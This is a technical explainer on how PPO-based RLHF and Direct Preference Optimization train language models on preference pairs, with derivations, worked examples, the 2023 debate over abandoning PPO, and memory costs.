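# The 2023 engineering case against PPO for aligning language models

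## How PPO and DPO train a language model on preferences

A pretrained language model can continue almost any text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but it needs more training to become an assistant. In mid-2023, someone doing that training outside a big laboratory usually started with a file of preference pairs and a model already fine-tuned on example answers, which replied to questions in roughly the right form. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a record of which one a person liked better. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset was one public source of such pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) used 160,000 English pairs from it, 118,000 about helpfulness and 42,000 about harmlessness.

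The practitioner wanted a model that gave the preferred kind of answer more often. The established method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, for its last step. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, does without reinforcement learning and fits the model to preference pairs with the sort of loss used to train classifiers. Over the following months, many researchers adopted DPO instead of PPO. Both methods start from the same mathematical objective.

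### The three stages of RLHF

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) laid out the pipeline for language models, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. The version most people had in mind in 2023 was from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

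First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers, called demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them with supervised learning, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, which had no human-written answers or labels, and PPO adjusted it so that the reward model gave its answers higher scores. The language model being trained in this stage is called the policy.

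A reward model is a language model with its final layer swapped out. In place of a probability for each possible next token, the new layer produces a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect such numbers with human choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

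$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

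Only gaps appear in this loss. Add 100 to every reward and no prediction changes, so the scale has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues picked one by shifting the scores until the human demonstrations averaged 0. (The same freedom makes the derivation of DPO possible, further down.)

For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they trained it on all the pairs from each prompt together. Reward models trained on some contractors' rankings predicted the other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, close to the rate of about 73% at which contractors agreed with one another.

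The third stage needs a goal, and "maximize the reward" will not do. A reward model has only seen responses of the kind that the fine-tuned model writes. Far away from those its scores mean little, and a policy with nothing to hold it back can drift into text that scores very well and reads badly, a failure known as reward over-optimization. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

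$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. Sample a response from the policy, divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the reference model gives it, take the logarithm, and average over many samples. The result is zero when the models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of distance. None of this is dated: *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the same objective.

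### The four models in a PPO run

PPO as people used it in 2023 involves four networks. The policy writes the responses, and the reward model scores them once they are finished. The reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The value model, or critic, predicts how much reward is still to come for an unfinished response. Training updates only the weights of the policy and the value model.

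As was common, Zheng and colleagues started the policy and the reference model as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned model, and the value model as a copy of the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used a policy, reward model and value model of the same size. It gave the value model its own weights, because sharing them with the policy let early value updates damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues instead trained policies of up to 175 billion parameters against a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for the value model.

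### One iteration of PPO

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, built an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They published every setting, so their run is a convenient example to follow.

At the start of each iteration, the policy takes a batch of 512 Reddit posts and writes one summary of each, at most 53 tokens long. These summaries are called rollouts. The program also stores the log-probability that the policy gave to each token it chose, since the update will need it. The whole run used a million rollouts, or around 1,950 batches, from a pool of 116,722 posts. Each post was used eight or nine times, and the policy, which had changed slightly in between, wrote a new summary each time.

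Next the reward model scores each post together with its summary. The score is taken at the end-of-text token, the only position where the model was trained to produce a meaningful score. In the reproduction, a summary without an end-of-text token gets a fixed score of −1.

Then come the KL penalties. The reference model reads the same summaries and reports the probability it would have given each token. The penalty at token $t$ is $\beta$ times

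$$k_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and $\theta$ for the policy's weights. If the policy gave a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, then $k_t$ is 0.69, and at $\beta=0.05$ the token costs 0.035. A token that the policy now finds less likely than the reference model does earns a small credit. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) sets out the resulting list of rewards, one per token. With $\beta$ written in, it is

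$$[-\beta k_1,\; -\beta k_2,\;\dots,\; R-\beta k_n],$$

with $R$ for the reward model's score. In one summary that Huang and colleagues plotted, the last token carried a score of 4.50 and the rewards on all the others were KL penalties. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the list adds up to the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio for the whole response. On average over samples, that is the objective above.

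*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* allowed for adjusting the coefficient $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence at a chosen target. By 2024 most implementations had switched to a constant $\beta$, according to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), whose own runs used 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models.

#### Estimating advantages

A 53-token response gets a single score at the end, so PPO estimates how much each token contributed to it. This estimate is the token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was after that token than the policy's average outcome from the same point. The update is meant to make tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely.

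This is the value model's job. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$, with $r_t$ now standing for the reward on that token, and compare predictions on either side of it:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If the predicted outlook improves after a token, $\delta_t$ is positive. (After the last token nothing is left to predict, so $V$ is zero there.) Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, working on simulated walking robots, combined these differences into one estimate:

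$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. A value below 1 distorts the estimate of the total reward even when the value model is perfect. Huang and colleagues set it to exactly 1, so the score at the end counts in full for every token. $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. At $\lambda=1$, the sum reduces to the rewards that followed minus the value model's prediction. This estimate is noisy but correct on average, even if the value model is poor. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* writes the advantage in this form. At $\lambda=0$, only the change in prediction across one token remains. This estimate is much less noisy, but it is wrong wherever the value model is wrong.

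The choice of $\lambda$ can determine whether PPO makes a token more or less likely. In an invented example, a three-token response has a final reward of 1.0, negligible KL penalties, and value predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 before the first, second and third tokens. The differences $\delta_t$ are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. With $\lambda=0$, these are the advantages, and PPO makes the second token less likely because the predicted value fell after it. With $\lambda=1$, the advantages are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, so PPO makes the second token more likely because the final reward was higher than the value predicted before that token. The usual setting of $\lambda=0.95$ gives advantages of 0.75, 0.47 and 0.60.

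Using 0.95 instead of 1 changes little over three tokens, but it matters over 53. The last difference then enters the first token's advantage with weight $0.95^{52}$, about 0.07, so most of the credit for a good ending reaches the opening words through the value model's predictions.

#### The clipped update

Now the policy changes. Fresh rollouts are expensive, so PPO passes over each batch several times, four in the reproduction. After the first step the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses, and PPO keeps track of the difference with a ratio for every token:

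$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it wrote the batch. It takes no fifth model, since the stored log-probabilities are enough. Maximizing $\rho_t\hat A_t$ pass after pass tends to produce updates so large that they wreck the policy. The remedy that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed was to maximize this instead:

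$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is usually 0.2. If a token has advantage +1, the objective rises with the token's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above that, the objective stays at 1.2 and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage is −1, the objective rises as the probability falls, until the ratio reaches 0.8.

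Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If a token with advantage −1 has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.3, the clipped term is −1.2 and the unclipped term is −1.3. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient can push the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to overshoot without preventing corrections. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the 2017 paper reports an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

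The clip and the KL penalty both hold the policy near an earlier version of itself, but the versions differ. The clip compares the policy with the version that began the current batch, so its reference point changes with each batch. Nearly two thousand small steps could still take the policy far from the fine-tuned model, so the KL penalty penalizes the total distance from that model.

#### Refitting the value model

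Last, PPO trains the value model to reduce the squared difference between its prediction at each token and the reward that followed. The value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions on unfinished text resemble the reward model's raw outputs, which are almost always negative before the end token. With training, it comes to behave like a reward model that can score an unfinished response, much as Huang and colleagues describe it. The program then discards the batch, and the new policy starts on the next 512 posts.

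Reinforcement learning made the InstructGPT models worse at some standard language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI added one more term to the training objective, which mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text. This recovered most of the lost performance.

### Deriving DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same objective, reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence, and uses its exact analytical solution. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the algebra line by line. The derivation has four main steps.

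**Step 1: the best policy in closed form.** Write out the KL divergence, divide by $\beta$ and flip the sign, and the problem becomes one of minimizing the average of

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$$

over responses drawn from $\pi$. Apart from a constant, this average is itself a KL divergence, between $\pi$ and the distribution

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

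A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Each response's probability under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta=0.1$, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by 2.7. If its reward is 1 higher, they are multiplied by 22,000.

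The formula can't be used directly because the normalizer $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens.

**Step 2: the reward as a log-ratio.** Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,h^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad h^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Any reward function can therefore be recovered from its optimal policy, up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

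**Step 3: the normalizer cancels.** The Bradley-Terry model only ever uses the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

What remains are four probabilities, and language models can compute all of them.

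**Step 4: the loss.** Put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimum stood, and fit it to the recorded choices in the same way as one fits a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio of step 2 with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$.

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the second stage of RLHF, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of the reward. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Lambert thinks people often miss this and assume DPO trains a policy without any reward model.

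The substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions. Two reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that every such family of rewards contains one that can take the log-ratio form. However, the algebra shows only that the two methods have the same optimum. PPO estimates its objective on responses that the current policy has just written, while DPO evaluates the policy only on responses in the preference dataset, so finite training runs can end in different places.

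Huang and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on the same preference pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. On validation data, the reward implied by DPO matched the human choice less often than the reward model did, at all three model sizes and across four random seeds. They suspected several causes, including that a reward model can change its score a lot through one linear layer, whereas DPO has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

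### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and about 0.37 times as likely to produce the rejected one.

The implied rewards are $0.1\times 2=0.2$ and $0.1\times(-1)=-0.1$, so the margin is 0.3. The probability the model assigns to the human's choice is $\sigma(0.3)=0.574$, and the loss is $-\log 0.574=0.554$. On the first step of training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, the margin was 0, the probability 0.5 and the loss 0.693. Because $\beta$ is small, quite a large change in the policy has reduced the loss only modestly. For the model to be 90% confident in this pair, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22.

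The gradient for the pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-0.3)$, or about 0.043. Here $\sigma(-0.3)=0.426$ is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being the preferred one. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it orders wrongly, and very little on pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

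Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same loss, since they also differ by 3. The loss can therefore fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further, and Huang and colleagues saw the implied rewards of both responses fall during their DPO runs.

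A DPO program resembles one for ordinary fine-tuning. For each pair, the policy and the reference model each add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in both responses, and the loss takes a few lines of code. Since the reference model never changes, one can run it over the whole dataset beforehand, store the results and leave it out of memory during training. The responses in the pairs must already have been generated, ideally by the same fine-tuned model that serves as the reference. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues make a stand-in by first fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

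The table shows the settings Huang and colleagues used for the summarization task. *REBEL* (2024), which proposes another algorithm and compares it with PPO and DPO, lists nearly the same values for both.

| | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Policy and value model (both in training); reward model and reference model (both frozen) | Policy (in training); reference model (frozen), or its stored log-probabilities |
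| Sample | A new response for every prompt in every batch: 1,000,000 over the run | Nothing during training; one pass over 92,858 existing pairs |
| Tune | Learning rate (3e-6), batch size (512), β (0.05), γ (1), λ (0.95), ε (0.2), passes per batch (4), weight of the value loss (0.1), sampling temperature (0.7), and the separate training of the reward model | Learning rate (3e-6), batch size (64), passes over the data (1), β (0.05) |

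## Three explanations for the move away from PPO

DPO replaced PPO gradually. When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models described as aligned had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject. It took until about the autumn for people to find suitable data and settings for DPO, including learning rates that Lambert describes as "surprisingly low". Then two open chat models that used DPO, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, did well, and many others took up the method.

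Some researchers blamed PPO's troubles on reinforcement learning itself, which they considered an unstable way to fit a language model to preferences (the algorithm explanation). Others thought PPO worked well for experienced users but that academics lacked the software and know-how (the tooling explanation). Still others wanted to keep reinforcement learning but thought PPO was needlessly complicated for the job (the simplification explanation).

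### The debate over whether RLHF needs reinforcement learning

The argument became public in late November 2023, mostly on Twitter. On 21 November Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, wrote that DPO was "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data", because it lacked exploration or a reward. Three days later Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, posted a page of modifications meant to answer theoretical objections from Google DeepMind. Rafael Rafailov, another co-author, listed experiments that people should run openly before declaring either algorithm better. On 29 November Sasha Rush asked whether PPO was "inherently necessary" for modern RLHF, which set off another long argument.

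This chronology comes from *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, which Nathan Lambert published in his newsletter, Interconnects, in December 2023. Lambert had built the RLHF team at Hugging Face and had recently joined the Allen Institute for AI, which made Tülu 2. He had good reason to favor DPO, but he thought the question was still open. He wrote that some models trained with PPO were strong and that nobody knew the method's real limits because of "how tricky it is to work with". He thought it was partly luck that the breakthrough models used DPO.

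Lambert also had evidence favoring reinforcement learning over DPO. The developers of Starling, a small open chat model, had found that online reinforcement learning gave comparably strong results once they had the right settings. A preliminary DPO run did not significantly improve on their starting model, possibly because that model had already undergone a form of offline preference training. Nvidia's researchers reported a slight edge for PPO over DPO, though Lambert pointed out that their DPO learning rate was higher than in more successful experiments. He called neither result conclusive and expected it to take at least another six months to learn how the methods differ.

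Several of the questions on Lambert's list concern what is lost by dropping reinforcement learning. The leading laboratories train the reward model and the policy separately, so different people can improve each one, whereas DPO merges the two. Some rewards are scores rather than comparisons, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. If nobody could turn such scores into useful preference pairs, Lambert wrote, "we will always need an RL-based alternative". He also wondered how an offline method makes up for lacking the feedback a policy gets when its own new responses are scored.

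Part of the disagreement was about terminology. In *RLHF 201*, a January 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast with Lambert, the hosts noted that DPO isn't technically RLHF and called it the "GPU Poor" version, meaning the one for people with few graphics processors. Lambert gave the distinction little weight. He said in the episode that reinforcement learning in language models was "pretty contrived" anyway, and he had argued in Interconnects that RLHF is further from traditional reinforcement learning than DPO is from RLHF. But he still thought the two methods differed in substance, and his slides for a Stanford lecture that spring, *Life after DPO* (2024), describe them as "very different optimizers".

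### The algorithm explanation

RLHF is "a complex and often unstable procedure", Rafailov and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the DPO paper, and further on they called the use of reinforcement learning on large language models "a major practical challenge". These are complaints that any frustrated user might make. The paper also contains an argument that the instability has a mathematical source, and it uses the normalizer $Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO. Subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward, and the RLHF objective for one prompt becomes

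$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

The new term leaves the best policy unchanged but affects training by serving as a baseline. It is a kind of average reward for the reference model's responses to the prompt, with extra weight on the good ones. Suppose nearly every response to an easy prompt scores about 8. Without a baseline, reinforcement learning makes every response it samples more likely, including a poor one that scores 7. Over many samples, better responses become more likely and poor ones less likely, but any single batch gives a very noisy estimate of the right direction, which can make learning unstable.

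PPO can use a trained value model to supply the baseline, but Rafailov and colleagues say this "can also be difficult to optimize". The reward of a human-written answer can serve as the baseline instead, which amounts to estimating an average from one sample. In DPO, the baseline cancels along with $Z(x)$, so there is no need to estimate it.

In July 2023, Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University and ByteDance reached a similar diagnosis on practical grounds. They wrote that with language models, "PPO suffers from sparse reward and inefficient exploration in word space". The reward is sparse because each response gets a single score at its end, and exploration is inefficient because PPO learns only from responses the policy generates. They thought these problems made PPO sensitive to its hyperparameters. PPO also has to coordinate four models, which makes it hard to scale up.

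If this explanation is right, better software should make PPO faster and less laborious, but it would still be unreliable. Careful tuning might bring PPO level with DPO but shouldn't put it clearly ahead, at least not with reasonable effort. Removing the value model without a good substitute should make results worse, because the value model reduces noise.

This explanation is ambiguous, though, about whether the fault lies with reinforcement learning in general or only with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to avoid reinforcement learning altogether, whereas Zheng and colleagues repaired PPO in a version they named PPO-max. A fault specific to PPO is not an argument against other online methods, so one can accept much of the criticism of PPO without adopting DPO. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, for example, wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* that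 PPO may suffer from "mode collapse, instability, and poor sample efficiency" (in mode collapse, the policy keeps producing a narrow range of responses). Their remedy was a different loss built on estimated advantages, which the Starling developers chose for their final model.

### The tooling explanation

In 2023 the most successful assistants, ChatGPT and Claude, came from laboratories that used PPO, while many of the best results on academic benchmarks came from DPO. This would be odd if PPO were a bad algorithm for language models. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) noted this "discrepancy" in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and asked whether DPO is "truly superior" and whether PPO's performance on the common benchmarks could be substantially improved. They suspected that academics had been running PPO badly, and tested this on dialogue and programming tasks.

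They had a theoretical reason to expect a well-run PPO to win. Imagine a prompt with three possible responses and a dataset with a single comparison, in which someone preferred the first response to the second. The reference model writes each of these two half of the time and never writes the third. For a policy that gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

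Any policy with $b=0$ and some probability left on the first response minimizes this. One such policy produces the first response 10% of the time and the third, which nobody has judged, the other 90%. PPO can't learn this policy, because its objective infinitely penalizes any response that the reference model never produces. The example is extreme, since a real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability. But it shows that a small dataset leaves many ways for the policy to go wrong on responses that nobody has compared.

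Some people who complained about the algorithm also supported the tooling explanation. In the same abstract where they described stable RLHF training as still a puzzle, Zheng and colleagues wrote that "the absence of open-source implementations has posed significant challenges", and they released their own code for that reason. They added that trial and error with large models cost so much that researchers hesitated to attempt the reinforcement-learning stage. They also stressed that accurate code matters, citing earlier work on PPO which suggested that much of the algorithm's success came from small programming choices.

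Unfamiliarity also played a part. On Latent Space, Lambert read out a passage from Meta's paper on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. According to the passage, reinforcement learning had seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to researchers in language processing and was known for instability, yet it proved highly effective. Lambert took this as the view of surprised sceptics, who also had Meta's money and a very large team.

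Lambert's judgement in Interconnects was close to this explanation, but broader. He wrote that open RLHF work had "more limitations with data and tooling and evaluation than optimizer choice", and he credited the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to good data and a search for the right settings. DPO's practical advantage was that programmers could add it to many existing toolkits, and for that reason he predicted in his 2024 slides that DPO models would outnumber all others. DPO's first months fit this account well, since people needed most of a summer to learn how to use it even though it was a far simpler method.

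The success of ChatGPT and Claude shows that PPO can work at the highest level, which counts against anyone who calls it unusable. But the laboratories behind those assistants also had better base models, more human feedback and far more computing power than a university group, so their success doesn't show how much PPO contributed. Measuring that requires running both methods on the same model and data. If the tooling explanation is right, PPO should win such a comparison once competent people have tuned it. Good open software and published recipes should also bring academics back to PPO, or at least remove most of their reasons for avoiding it. The explanation implies very little about the effect of dropping parts of PPO. If small details matter as much as its supporters believe, careless cuts should do damage, but a simpler program also has fewer places for mistakes.

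### The simplification explanation

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) at the company Cohere thought that the critics of PPO were wrong to abandon RL along with it. They wrote in *Back to Basics* in February 2024 that "PPO is not the right tool for doing RL in RLHF", but they objected just as firmly to DPO and its relatives, whose inventors "fail to question whether a simpler solution within an RL paradigm exists". Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) had made much the same case the previous October in *ReMax*, which has a section headed "PPO is not the Best Fit for RLHF".

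Their starting point was to ask why PPO has a value model in the first place. In games and robotics, an action can lead to different results on different occasions, and a value model averages over this luck, so that past experience goes further. It also lets a program estimate how an episode will end without playing it to the end, which saves time when episodes are slow. Li and colleagues argue that neither reason carries over to RLHF:

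- Finishing a response and scoring it takes seconds with a model of moderate size.
- The environment is deterministic. When the policy picks a token, the next state is the old text plus that token, and the reward model always gives the same text the same score.
- The reward comes only at the end, so there are no intermediate rewards for a value model to add up.

What remains is a large extra network that needs memory for its own training.

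Ahmadian and colleagues extend the argument to the rest of PPO. Researchers developed it for policies that start out random, where a bad update can be ruinous. A language model that has gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning starts out competent, and at each step it puts most of its probability on a few of the tokens in its vocabulary. Its gradients should therefore be much less erratic, so it makes little sense to accept the value model's errors in exchange for less noise (the trade-off that $\lambda$ controls). Clipping guards against large jumps, which should be rare when the policy changes slowly. Treating each token as a separate action also seems unnecessary to them. Only a finished response earns a real reward, so one can treat the whole response as a single action.

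Ahmadian and colleagues disagree with Zheng and colleagues about what the same two facts imply. Zheng and colleagues argue that a single reward at the end makes learning hard and that a huge vocabulary makes exploration inefficient. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the single reward makes the problem simpler, and that the vocabulary hardly matters because the model already gives nearly all of it negligible probability. Who is right depends on how good the starting model is and whether the desired responses are already among those it tends to write.

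The two teams behind the simplification explanation don't fully agree on noise either. Li and colleagues first tried REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that does little more than make well-rewarded responses more likely, and it failed because its gradients were too noisy. Ahmadian and colleagues consider such noise a minor concern in RLHF and report good results from the same family of methods. The baseline may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' failed version had none, and both teams recommend methods that subtract one without training a value model to estimate it. So Rafailov and colleagues were probably right that a baseline matters, and the dispute is over whether it has to take a lot of computation.

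If this explanation is right, removing the value model, and perhaps the clipping, should not reduce quality. Better software would make PPO more efficient, but it would still run parts that nobody needs. A simple online method should match or beat PPO, and it should also beat DPO because it learns from the policy's own responses. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't study reward over-optimization, which is relevant because a method that is better at raising the reward model's score might also be quicker to exploit that model's mistakes.

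The explanation still appears in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, which describes the value model as a second network that roughly doubles the memory and whose errors end up "quietly poisoning the policy's updates". But the explanation assumes quick episodes and a deterministic environment, and a model that spends an hour calling outside tools with unpredictable results has neither.

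### Where the explanations agree and where they part

All three explanations can be partly true of the same failed run. A value model adds settings. If nobody has written down good choices for them, a newcomer picks bad ones, the run collapses, and the newcomer concludes that reinforcement learning is unstable. Ahmadian and colleagues list the "niche expertise" that PPO requires among its faults, which is a complaint about know-how as much as about the algorithm. It is also possible that DPO was the sensible choice for a small group in 2023 even though PPO could produce a better model.

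The explanations do lead to different expectations on six points, some of which their holders never spelled out:

| | Algorithm | Tooling | Simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A lasting cost of training with several models | A problem that engineers can largely solve | Mostly the cost of the value model |
| Software | Saves time, but runs stay unstable | Removes most of the difficulty | Helps, but PPO stays more complicated than the task requires |
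| Settings | PPO is sensitive by nature | PPO is manageable with a published recipe | Fewer parts leave fewer settings |
| Reward upkeep | A reason to avoid a separate reward model | Routine work for a well-equipped team | Still necessary |
| Quality when well run | PPO gains no clear lead over DPO | PPO overtakes DPO | Simpler online methods match or beat PPO, and beat DPO |
| Value model | Hard to train, and risky to drop without a good substitute | Useful when set up properly | Unnecessary |

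Reward upkeep is the least settled of the three explanations. RLHF assumes that a reward model trained on one set of responses can judge the new ones that the policy writes later. The Google DeepMind theory paper that Mitchell was answering described this as one of RLHF's two basic approximations and said that DPO bypasses it. The other, which DPO keeps, is that individual scores can stand in for comparisons. Xu and colleagues argue instead that DPO has a similar problem with unfamiliar responses, except that the error goes straight into the policy, with no separate reward model to inspect or retrain. REINFORCE drops the value model but doesn't solve this problem, because it relies on the reward model's scores just as PPO does.

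## How much memory and compute PPO needed

Training Llama 7B with PPO in the open-source AlpacaFarm library took eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs), according to Sun, Gupta and Iyyer in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023). The GPUs had 640 GB of memory in total, 80 GB each, while the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 GB. Much of the difference comes from the extra data a program has to store for each weight it trains, and PPO trains two models while running two more.

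### The arithmetic for 7 billion parameters

Language models are usually trained in mixed precision with an optimizer called Adam. Most of the computation uses 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, but training also keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. Adam adds two 32-bit running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per weight in total, with 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 4 for each average. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) give the same total. A frozen model needs only its 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes each.

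With 7 billion parameters, a model in training therefore takes 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB.

| | In training | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Policy, 112 GB | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy, 112 GB | Reference model, 14 GB | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy, 112 GB | None | 112 GB |
| PPO, four models of equal size | Policy and value model, 224 GB | Reference and reward models, 28 GB | 252 GB |

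By this count, PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO. The value model accounts for 112 GB of the extra 126 GB, and the reward model accounts for the other 14 GB.

The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a program keeps from the forward pass to compute gradients. These grow with the amount of text. Rajbhandari and colleagues give a rule of thumb for models like GPT-2. Applied to Llama 7B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, it gives about 2.5 GB for one 800-token sequence. DPO needs activations for both responses in a pair, and PPO needs them for both the policy and the value model, so neither has a clear advantage in activation memory.

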